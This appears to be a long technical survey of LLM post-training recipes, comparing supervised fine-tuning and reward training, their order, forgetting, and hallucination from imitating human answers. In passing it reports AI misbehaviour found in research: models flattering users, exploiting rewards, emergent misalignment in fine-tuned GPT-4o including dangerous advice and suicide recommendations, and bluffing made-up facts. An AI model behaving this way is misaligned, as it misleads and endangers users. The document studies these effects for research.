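The fusion stage had a side effect that the developers had not trained for. If they interrupted the model's reasoning and inserted an instruction to answer now, it gave an answer based on its reasoning so far. Each demonstration in the training data had contained either complete reasoning or no reasoning.

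Some versions of SAIL-VL2, a family of models that answer questions about images as well as text, were trained in the same four-stage pattern. The first stage was SFT on 400,000 worked solutions, each written by a model that had seen both the question and the correct answer. The second was reward training with automatic checks. In the third, the developers fine-tuned the model on a million examples, of which 900,000 were direct answers and 100,000 were the model's own best reasoning from the second stage. The direct answers drew on public collections that the developers had re-annotated with other companies' models. The reasoning examples account for more than a tenth of the loss because they are longer and the loss is computed per token. The last stage was again reward training, with separate scores for the answer, the reasoning and the format.

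Both recipes use imitation to restore something the first reward left out. Both also include the model's own reasoning in the data, so that the new material doesn't displace that reasoning.

### Merging several specialists

The Chinese company StepFun used imitation differently in training Step 3.5 Flash. It started from one SFT model and used reward training to turn it into specialists for mathematics, programming, science, tool use, long documents, human preference and multi-step tasks. The specialists then answered a shared set of prompts. StepFun used rejection sampling to remove answers that mixed languages or reasoned for too long, and fine-tuned a single student on the rest. Like DeepSeek with Dev3, it started the student from a checkpoint that had not yet been through post-training. The student then went through another round of reward training.

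*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) gives two reasons for training separate specialists and then merging them. When one run of reward training mixes mathematics, programming and tool use, gains in one eventually reduce ability in another, and separate specialists avoid this conflict. Different teams can also train the specialists in parallel. DeepSeek merged six specialists into V3.2 through SFT, and Microsoft merged three into MAI-Thinking-1. Both models then had a final round of reward training.

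In January 2026 Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash replaced the written demonstrations with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, the specialist for that subject gives its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra extended this to more than ten teachers. The practice was not universal by June, when Lambert and Timbers found no mention of it for Kimi K2.5. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) listed OpenAI's latest GPT models among those trained this way. How much of the specialists' skill the student keeps matters more as labs put more compute into reward training. The same lecture includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, mostly reward training, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined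 compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

In some of these recipes, imitation comes last. *InfiX-V1* (2026) fine-tuned several models on public and synthetic data, then used reward training to turn them into specialists. It created the student by merging the weights of fine-tuned models that had not yet had reward training and giving the result a light round of SFT. The final stage distilled more than ten teachers into the student, using each reward-trained teacher on the kind of prompt it had trained on. The student minimised the reverse KL divergence, which is possible because a language model teacher, unlike a human trainer, gives exact probabilities.

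Ending training this way can do little to correct the effects of a flawed reward. If the human-preference specialist has learned to flatter from users' clicks, it assigns higher probabilities to flattering answers, and the student learns to flatter too.

### Recipes that end with a reward

Some developers use SFT only at the start. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model trained with one long SFT stage, followed by four stages of reward training. The first three used puzzles, mathematics and code, almost all with automatic checks. The fourth was for chat, style and following instructions, which R1's developers had partly handled with SFT. For prompts with explicit instructions, a program first checked whether the answer obeyed them. If it didn't, the reward was zero, whatever the reward model's score. The model's headline mathematics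 scores come from just before this fourth stage, so we can't tell from them whether it did any damage.

Amazon's Rufus-Air has seven reward stages after SFT. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ordered them from the hardest reward to exploit to the easiest. Reasoning and programming came first, and RLHF with a learned reward model came last, to minimize the time the model trained on the most exploitable reward. They point out that later stages can still overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones, because every stage changes the same parameters.

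That last point also applies to a final imitation stage. Chang and colleagues relied on keeping theirs short. Similarly, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

This worked fairly well for Rufus-Air. The last stage raised its win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult ArenaHard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The instruction-following and mathematics scores that Chang and colleagues monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. A language model judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so these win rates don't measure what people prefer. An earlier attempt with unfiltered prompts had noticeably hurt programming and instruction-following. Still, the results suggest that a developer can improve a reward-trained model's manner without demonstrations.

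### Who writes the demonstrations now

| Recipe | SFT data before reward training | SFT data after reward training | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Partly R1-Zero, with human corrections | Dev2's selected answers, and general data largely written by models | Reward |
| Qwen3, largest models | QwQ-32B | The model's own selected answers, and quick answers by unnamed authors | Reward |
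| SAIL-VL2, reasoning versions | Includes solutions written by models | The model's own selected answers, and public data re-annotated by models | Reward |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Partly synthetic | Selected answers by reward-trained specialists | Reward |
| InfiX-V1 | Public and synthetic data | A light mixed set before distillation | Distillation |
| ZAYA1-8B | Mostly long reasoning, from unnamed data sets | None | Reward |
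| Rufus-Air | 17 public data sets, many with model-written answers | None | Reward |

None of these recipes ends with training on answers that people wrote, and neither does any in Lambert and Timbers' survey. Some company may well do this without saying so. The leading American developers publish much less about their training than DeepSeek or Alibaba, and a few hundred human-written examples would be easy to leave out of a technical report. But no published recipe shows how well it works.

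Human demonstrations used to play a larger part. Contractors wrote the whole first training set for InstructGPT. OpenAI soon began mixing in model-written answers. It trained text-davinci-002, released in 2022, by SFT on human demonstrations and model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

A year later, Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected 27,540 handwritten demonstrations for Llama 2. They compared a sample of these with the fine-tuned model's own answers and found that the model's were often about as good. They concluded that annotators should spend more time comparing answers and less time writing them. They also noticed that the quality of the writing varied considerably between annotators, and that the model learned to imitate the poor answers as well as the good ones, as one would expect from the SFT loss.

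For reasoning, Guo and colleagues went further and argued that human solutions can limit a model. People tend to leave out the steps in which they check their work or change their minds, so a model that copies their solutions doesn't learn to do either. Worked solutions are also expensive. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* likewise says that teaching a model by showing it the steps takes a lot of human-annotated data, which reward training doesn't need. R1-Zero's results support the argument for problems with checkable answers. They are weak evidence about the ramipril question, where the trainer may know something that no available check can test.

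For tasks without a reliable reward, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek still used human annotation to create the supervised data, and they limited reward training to a few hundred steps. "Annotation" can mean writing answers or only checking them.

Experts also still write a lot of material other than demonstrations. For example, Olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote some of the science problems that Amazon used to test Rufus-Air. Companies also pay for finished professional work. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than a hundred former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. A developer can use such a financial model as a demonstration, or as a reference answer for scoring the model's own attempts in reward training.

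## What imitation does to a model already trained on reward

SFT after reward training moves the model towards a target that doesn't depend on the reward, so the model will probably lose some reward. A short derivation gives the size of the loss if both stages run to completion. In at least one experiment, the loss was larger than the derivation can explain. The best-supported explanation so far is that the model was copying text it would hardly ever have written itself.

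### What leaving the best policy costs

Reward training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E stands for the average over the model's own answers to prompt x. As in the ramipril table, the best policy π* is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). If Z(x) is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1, taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the two policies:

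r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

If we put this into J, the reference model appears once in the reward and once in the penalty, and the two cancel. That leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero for π* and negative for any other policy π, so π falls short of π* by exactly β KL(π‖π*), regardless of how the developer produced π.

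Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference model picks each half the time, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(r/β) is then 7.39 for the good answer and 1 for the bad one, so the best policy picks the good answer 7.39/8.39 of the time, or 88%. Now a developer fine-tunes the model on trainers who pick the good answer 60% of the time, until it matches them. The divergence from the best policy is

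0.6 log(0.6/0.881) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.119) ≈ 0.254

and the cost is half of that, 0.127. The average reward falls by more, from 0.88 to 0.60. Some of this comes back because the model is now closer to the reference model, which cuts its penalty from 0.16 to 0.01.

J can fall even when the reward rises. If the trainers pick the good answer every time, a model that matches them earns an average reward of 1 instead of 0.88, but its J is still about 0.06 below the best because it has moved further from the reference model. A drop in J is also only as meaningful as the reward. If the reward came from users' clicks, and the answer with a reward of 1 was the flattering one, a developer might gladly accept a drop of 0.127 to get rid of it.

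### A theorem for each order

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that whichever of these two stages comes second partly undoes the first.

The analysis of SFT followed by reward training assumes that SFT has matched the demonstrations exactly and that reward training then reaches π*. The SFT loss on the demonstrations must then rise or stay the same, because a model that matches the data exactly already has the lowest possible loss. In the two-answer example, with trainers who pick each answer half the time, the loss rises by 0.43 nats.

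For the opposite order, where SFT follows reward training, Niu and colleagues prove that SFT lowers the average reward. They assume that SFT moves the policy by a KL divergence between some minimum and some maximum, and that, near the reward-trained policy, the average reward falls at least in proportion to the KL divergence from that policy. More generally, they assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution and that the reward has a limit.

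The conclusion depends mostly on that last condition. The condition holds exactly for J, as the derivation above shows, with β as the constant of proportionality. But Niu and colleagues state their theorem for the average reward without the penalty, for which the condition can fail. For example, trainers who always pick the good answer raise the average reward from 0.88 to 1. We can therefore rely on the conclusion only if no policy that SFT can reach earns more reward than the reward-trained one.

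A weaker result in the same paper is more useful for planning a final imitation stage, because it implies that a very light stage can't change the average reward much. If SFT moves the policy by an average KL divergence of at most B, the average reward can't rise by more than R√(2B), where R is the largest absolute reward. The same argument gives the same limit on how far it can fall. With rewards between −1 and 1, a move of 0.005 nats can change the average reward by at most 0.1.

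Niu and colleagues also tried both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which had to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. The 10,657 sentences and their labels came from the linguistics literature, so people had supplied the answers. A correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one −1. When reward training came second, the loss on the demonstrations jumped at once and eventually exceeded that of the original model. When SFT came second, the average reward dropped sharply. After two passes over the data it was 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), compared with 0.385 (about 69%) for the original model. The researchers accepted a verdict in any format at this point, so formatting alone doesn't explain the drop.

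The theorem doesn't explain this drop well. The demonstrations were the correct labels, so a model that copied them perfectly would have earned the highest possible reward. The cause must be in the training process, perhaps overfitting or too high a learning rate (the size of each training step). The scores are also low. About 70% of the sentences in this collection are grammatical, so a model that called every sentence grammatical would have done about as well.

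### The same demonstrations, before and after the reward

Fu and colleagues ran the order experiment on a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 46,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the demonstrations, and a program discarded those whose answers it couldn't verify, so no human trainer's answers were involved. In the reward stage a correct answer earned 1 and anything else 0. The scores are percentages:

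| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 14.1 | 64.8 | 34.0 |
| SFT | 21.2 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| Reward | 21.2 | 83.6 | 49.4 |
| Reward, then SFT | 10.5 | 73.6 | 37.4 |
| Reward, then SFT with a KL penalty | 13.1 | 70.2 | 38.3 |
| SFT, then reward | 24.5 | 86.4 | 52.5 |

SFT removed 12 of the 15 points that reward training had added. On AIME, the model scored lower than it had before any training.

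The change of target can't explain this. DeepSeek-R1 is far better at these problems than any model in the table, so a model that copied it perfectly would have improved. SFT on the same demonstrations took the pretrained model to 47.3. The target of SFT doesn't depend on where training starts, so a model that got close to it should have ended near 47.3 in either order. This one ended ten points lower. Either reward training had made the model harder to train by imitation, or SFT did some damage while moving the model toward the target.

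Fu and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit the damage, and took the small improvement as a sign that this order is fundamentally unsuitable. But the penalty they describe pulls the model towards the original pretrained model, not the reward-trained one, so it doesn't protect what the model learned from reward. The scores with the penalty are also almost identical, test by test, to those they report for SFT with a KL penalty and no reward training, which average 38.2. The penalised stage may have erased everything the model learned from reward, or the same run may appear twice. Either way, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty towards the reward-trained model would work.

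Plain SFT averages 47.3 in the order experiment but 54.3 in the paper's main comparison, so small differences in the table mean little, though the 12-point drop is larger than this 7-point gap. The SFT stage was also heavy, with three passes over long worked solutions at five times the learning rate of the reward stage. Training on a few hundred short replies would be much milder.

### Lost flexibility or overwritten weights

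Fu and colleagues explain the drop through entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are. A model that is certain of its next token has an entropy of zero. After reward training, the model's entropy was very low. When SFT began, entropy rose sharply as accuracy fell, then declined slowly and levelled off after about 90 steps. In a pretrained model that went straight to SFT, entropy rose briefly and then kept falling while the scores improved. Fu and colleagues conclude that reward training reduces a model's plasticity, its capacity to keep learning.

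The gradient of the SFT loss may explain the sudden rise. Suppose reward training has raised the probability of the model's favourite token from 0.6 to 0.98. If the demonstration uses a different token, the downward push on the favourite token's logit is now 0.98 instead of 0.6, and the loss on the demonstrated token is at least 3.9 nats instead of at least 0.9. SFT therefore pushes a confident model much harder wherever its favourite token differs from the demonstrated one. This doesn't explain why the model's entropy later stops falling. The order experiment didn't vary entropy alone, so low entropy could be a symptom of whatever makes the model hard to teach.

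Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest a different explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, which is that SFT overwrites the smaller changes reward training made to the weights. They measured how far each kind of training moved a model's weights, and SFT moved them much further in every layer.

Those small changes seem to matter more. Yuan and colleagues trained a model with each method and then undid a random half of the changes to its weights. The reward-trained model's average score fell from 35.5% to 29.9%, while the SFT model's fell only from 29.3% to 28.4%. Undoing a tenth of the SFT changes raised that model's score slightly.

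They then alternated the two kinds of training on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. During each SFT round they froze the parameters that reward training had changed most, which raised the average score from 34.0% to 38.4%. Computing the SFT loss only on tokens where the model was uncertain raised it to 39.2%, and doing both raised it to 40.0%. This is better evidence than measuring distance, because they intervened on the supposed cause. But freezing parameters also restricts SFT in general, and in this set-up another reward round could repair the damage from each SFT round. Yuan and colleagues present overwriting as a hypothesis, and say the effect might reverse if reward training made the larger changes.

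### GPT-4o on human-written answers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, includes a side experiment that comes closer to a final imitation stage on human-written answers. The paper is mainly about models that become malicious in general after fine-tuning on narrowly bad answers, such as insecure code. In an appendix, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten collections of human-written text, including code, solutions to mathematics problems, and answers to general questions. Some collections were deliberately faulty and others were good. GPT-4o wrote prompts for any code that lacked them.

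They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Within 5 to 10 training steps, the fine-tuned models began to give incoherent and mildly misaligned answers.

One of these models had trained on ordinary Python functions. The grader marked 2% of its answers as misaligned and 8% as incoherent. When a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, the model suggested asking politely, then putting up a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning. When another user asked about a pan of burning oil, it rightly warned against water but also recommended flour, which can catch fire.

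Incoherence and misalignment appeared together. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every collection. The effect therefore looks more like a model producing strange text, some of which happens to be harmful, than like malice. Good data caused nearly as much misalignment as faulty data, and an internal feature that the researchers had linked to malicious answers was not very active.

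The results were worse for a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before any fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, including some that recommended suicide to people who had asked about ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised that figure up to threefold while the answers stayed coherent, though the misaligned answers were mostly on the same few topics. Late SFT can also improve behaviour. The main part of the paper reports that brief fine-tuning on good answers written by GPT-4o reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

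To find out what was wrong with the human data, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in four collections as lightly as possible. Many of the rewrites look almost identical to the originals at a glance, but models trained on them were less incoherent and less misaligned.

The researchers suspect that the trouble comes from training on off-policy text, and they connect it with an earlier report that reward-trained models do badly after off-policy SFT. A person's answer contains words that the model would almost never choose. Replacing a token with probability 0.001 with a synonym at 0.5 lowers the loss by 6.2 nats, about the combined loss of nine tokens at 0.5. A light rewrite can therefore remove much of the pressure on the model without noticeably changing what the answer says.

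This hypothesis fits the results, but the experiment tests only part of it. GPT-4o may have corrected small errors as it rewrote, so the new text could be better as well as more familiar. A rewrite by another model would help separate the effects of quality and familiarity. More importantly, Wang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a version of GPT-4o without reward training, so we can't tell whether reward training made the model fragile. They acknowledge that models without such training might behave differently.

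### Why a model's own text does less damage

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied a more general version of the problem. They trained a small instruction-following model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They repeated the training dozens of times with different settings, using either SFT or reward training without a KL penalty, and then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. For the same gain on the new task, the reward-trained models kept their old abilities almost intact, while the SFT models lost a good deal, especially when trained on mathematics.

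The KL divergence between the new model and the old one, measured on prompts from the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition network that the researchers could train to completion many times. The size of the change in the weights did not reliably predict forgetting, which counts against the simplest form of Yuan and colleagues' explanation.

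The image task also shows why the source of the answers matters. The network has to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any even label is correct for an even digit. Suppose that, given a handwritten 4, the network assigns 60% probability to the label 4, 20% to the label 8, and a combined 20% to the odd labels. The nearest policy that is always right drops the odd labels and keeps the ratio of 4 to 8, so 4 gets 75% and 8 gets 25%. Its KL divergence from the old policy is −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. A policy that always answers 8 is equally accurate, but its divergence is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

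Reward training strengthens correct answers that the network already gives, so it tends to finish near the first policy. SFT trains the network to match the labels. If every even digit is labeled 8, SFT moves the network toward the second policy, and the network loses more of its other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues then used SFT to train a model on labels from the nearest always-right policy, and the model forgot even less than with reward training. SFT on the outputs of a reward-trained model matched reward training. The difference therefore comes from the training text, not the SFT loss. It also doesn't come from training against wrong answers, which reward training does and SFT doesn't.

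These experiments measured the loss of general abilities, whereas a final imitation stage puts a recently rewarded skill at risk. But the argument doesn't depend on how the model acquired the ability. The argument also fits Alibaba's decision to use reasoning selected from the reward-trained model's own outputs when it added quick answers to Qwen3. Of all the policies that are always right, rejection sampling produces the one closest to the model being sampled, at least when the check is reliable.

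Rejection sampling doesn't help when the model never finds a right answer. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, start instead from an expert's solution and gradually turn it into something the model might have written. At each step, their program proposes an altered version and rejects it if the final answer is no longer correct or, for factual material, if a grading model finds that the content has changed. Otherwise, the probability of accepting it depends largely on how likely the model is to write it compared with the current version. Karan and colleagues prove that no step can increase the KL divergence of the demonstrations from the model.

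On chemistry problems, SFT on the altered solutions gave better results than SFT on the originals and preserved more of the model's general knowledge and mathematics. It also did better on both counts than a strong on-policy method with access to the same expert solutions. This supports the off-policy hypothesis more directly than the GPT-4o rewrites do, because the procedure specifically targets how probable the text is to the model. The procedure requires a way to check that each version keeps the content, which is easy for the answer to a chemistry problem but much harder for a reply about ramipril, where a small change of wording could turn good advice into bad.

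### Imitation has costs when it comes first

According to Jiang and colleagues, SFT followed by reward training typically gives the highest reported performance. SFT can also do damage in this order, but the reward training that follows may repair it.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked this process in a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In an out-of-distribution test (one unlike the training data), they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Scores under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, even though the model kept improving under the old one. Reward training recovered some of the loss, but scores rarely exceeded their early peak.

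The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on worked mathematics solutions and tested it on six benchmarks outside mathematics. The average score fell from 55.3% at its early peak to 51.1% at the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6% after reward training. Truthfulness fell from 67.0% to 59.5% and recovered to 65.2%, but instruction-following fell from 61.4% to 52.1% and stayed there. When SFT is the last stage, no later training can reverse these losses.

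Reward training can't repair every SFT model. In the card game, it helped only when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. A weaker model produces too few correct answers to reinforce, and a stronger one produces too few wrong answers to learn from.

A high score after SFT can therefore be a misleading guide to the result after reward training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters through both stages. In their experiments with Llama 3, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reward training. Eight passes over the same demonstrations gave a better SFT score than two, but a visibly worse final result. Training on the shortest demonstrations raised the SFT score quickly, but those models then gained much less from reward training.

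Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on reasoning examples the model hasn't trained on, which rises when SFT goes on too long. The other is how often the model solves a problem at least once in many attempts, which matters because reward training can only strengthen correct answers that the model produces.

Developers can make the same mistake when choosing an SFT method. *PriFT* (2026) reports that dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to unlikely tokens, produced a stronger model than plain SFT, but that this model then improved less during reward training. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that, on logic puzzles, training one small Qwen3 model only on tokens it already gave a high probability led to the best score after SFT and the worst after reward training.

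Zhang and colleagues also blame off-policy text. A demonstration may continue from some token in a way that the model never would. The model rarely produces that continuation during reward training, so what it learned from that token is of little use. They therefore give a token less weight when the rest of the demonstration is much less likely under the model in training than under the model that wrote it. When Qwen3-8B wrote the demonstrations, this weighting raised a smaller Qwen3 model's score on the puzzles, measured after reward training, from 13.1% to 38.3%.

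## When the trainer knows something the model does not

A person's answer can contain facts the model never learned, as well as words it would never choose. In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped develop InstructGPT, argued in a public lecture at Berkeley that copying such answers teaches a model to make things up. Berkeley News published the lecture as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

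### Two factual questions

According to The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from that graph. If a demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction, almost any model already has that fact, so it learns to output facts it has stored. If another demonstration gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model has no stored title to output, but the loss still pushes it to give one.

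Suppose that, when asked about an unfamiliar film, the model says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise picks one of 50 plausible titles, each with 1% probability. If we treat each answer as a single token, the demonstration pushes *Solo* up by 0.99 and "I don't know" down by 0.5. A demonstration about another unfamiliar film pushes up a different title but again pushes "I don't know" down. The titles have little in common, so the lesson most likely to carry over to new questions is to name a title.

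The opposite can happen when the model knows more than the trainer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, and the trainer writes, "I'm not sure, but an atlas would tell you." The model may know that the capital is Punta Gorda. Training on the trainer's reply then lowers the probability of the right answer, and enough demonstrations like this teach the model to withhold facts it has. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warns about this for models that copy another model's answers, including its refusals. Human trainers can look things up, so their demonstrations probably cause more bluffing than withholding.

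A careful trainer can't avoid either problem, because the trainer doesn't know what the model knows.

One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that the InstructGPT models trained only by SFT had made things up less often than those with RLHF. But those figures came from tasks like summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, and Goldberg applies the argument only to questions the model must answer from memory. Other readers raised a better objection, which needs an experiment to answer, when they asked why the model wouldn't simply learn that the film's title is *Solo*.

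### Copying someone who can see more

*Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already made a more general argument. Suppose a pharmacist can see each patient's record when answering the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" The right answer is yes for 70% of patients and no for the rest, and the pharmacist always gets it right. A developer collects the questions and answers as demonstrations but leaves out the records.

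If h stands for the record, the distribution the model learns is

P(y|x) = Σ P(h|x) · P(y|x, h), summed over h

Sampling an answer from this distribution is the same as inventing a record at random and answering as confidently as if it were on the screen. The model answers yes for 70% of patients, whatever tablets they take, so it is wrong for 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42% of them. It also never outputs a question about which tablets they take, because the pharmacist never had to ask. Yet its loss is as low as it can be without the records. The theorem by Foster and colleagues doesn't help here, because the quality of an answer depends on something outside the prompt. Under that theorem, a model close to its trainers is nearly as good as they are.

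Gao was most worried that a developer who forgets to supply some piece of information gets no warning of this failure. It can happen even when the demonstrator has seen nothing extra. If an expert is better at mental arithmetic than the model, the model will learn to use a calculator as rarely as the expert does.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that the imitator also draws a false conclusion about cause and effect. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every demonstration ends with a prize. A model trained on these demonstrations, without being told where the prize is, picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. The expert chose the box because the prize was in it, and the model treats its own choice as if it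 had the same cause.

They also tried a version with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator starts with machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as an expert's, it still gives machine 3 a 33% chance of being the best, and each of the others 17%. If it learns only from the result, machine 3 drops to 8% and the others rise to 23% each. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, imitators that treated their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice. In one of those runs, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds. Imitators that learned only from results found the best machine in all three runs.

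A language model reads its own earlier words the same way it reads anyone else's. If it invents a film title in its first sentence, it may then treat the title as something a knowledgeable person wrote. Ortega and colleagues point out that a larger model or more demonstrations won't remove this problem, though it resembles the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed. They propose letting the learner act and then having the expert reveal what the expert would have done. Recorded demonstrations don't allow this, because a recording doesn't show what would have followed a different action.

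The problem is negligible when the model can infer the hidden information from its input. A developer can therefore add the patient's record, or the web page the trainer consulted, to the prompt. That doesn't work for facts the trainer remembers. But a remembered fact such as a film's title is the same in every conversation, unlike a patient's record, so the model could learn it from the demonstrations.

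### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effects of fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. For each question they collected 170 answers from the pretrained model, using ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on the true answers, using training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

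The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown facts did clear harm. A straight-line fit gave

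accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U the same for unknown facts. If half the facts are unknown, learning all of them costs about 4 points. The measured accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training only on unknown facts was much worse. On questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes. This loss goes beyond Schulman's argument, which concerns questions the model can't answer. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training set.

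These results are fairly reassuring for a short final imitation stage, because one or two passes over a few hundred replies would probably leave most of the unfamiliar facts unlearned. But Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on very short answers, and later work found damage with less training.

### What the model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Quagmires*) tested Schulman's prediction more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They hypothesized that a model that can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still lower its loss by learning what those answers are like as a group. It would then make the same sort of blind guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

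Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in the first model's training set, and were half B and half C in the second's. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C. The answers to the familiar training questions were evenly spread in both sets, so they can't explain the difference.

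In a second experiment the researchers used trivia questions and three training sets:

- With true answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, it said "I don't know" more and more often.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed without regard to familiarity, it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

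The last of these results is the most useful for anyone hiring trainers. Trainers admit ignorance when they themselves don't know something. Unless the model happens to be ignorant of the same things, telling trainers to be humble teaches the model how often to hedge but not when.

### Bluffing and forgetting

The loss of known facts may have a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts interfere with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. After they taught a model that an invented city, Bergadena, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when it learned many facts of this kind. If the model had been learning a general habit of bluffing, the form of the name shouldn't have mattered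 so much. Self-distillation, which trains the model partly to reproduce its own earlier predictions, reduced the forgetting while still letting it learn the new facts.

I think this corrects how people read the 2024 results but does not refute Schulman's prediction. Interference explains errors about Milan, which the model knew about, but the guesses in the Llama 2 experiments were about things the model had never known.

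Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that only three passes of fine-tuning on new facts could seriously reduce a model's accuracy on facts it already knew. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught a small Qwen model some of these facts in a preparatory round of pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When every fact about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. The fall was much smaller when the model already knew some of the training facts about that attribute.

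The model had also begun to attend less to the person's name in the question. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of that attention and reduced the errors. This suggests ending a final imitation stage with questions the model can already answer, though the main experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### Fitting demonstrations to the model

Developers can also find out what the model knows before they train it. They ask it each question many times, keep the trainer's answer where the model is often right, and write "I don't know" where it never is. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the training set in which half the facts were unknown. From the accuracies and response rates they report, we can work out what happened to every 100 test questions:

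| Answers to unknown facts in training | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

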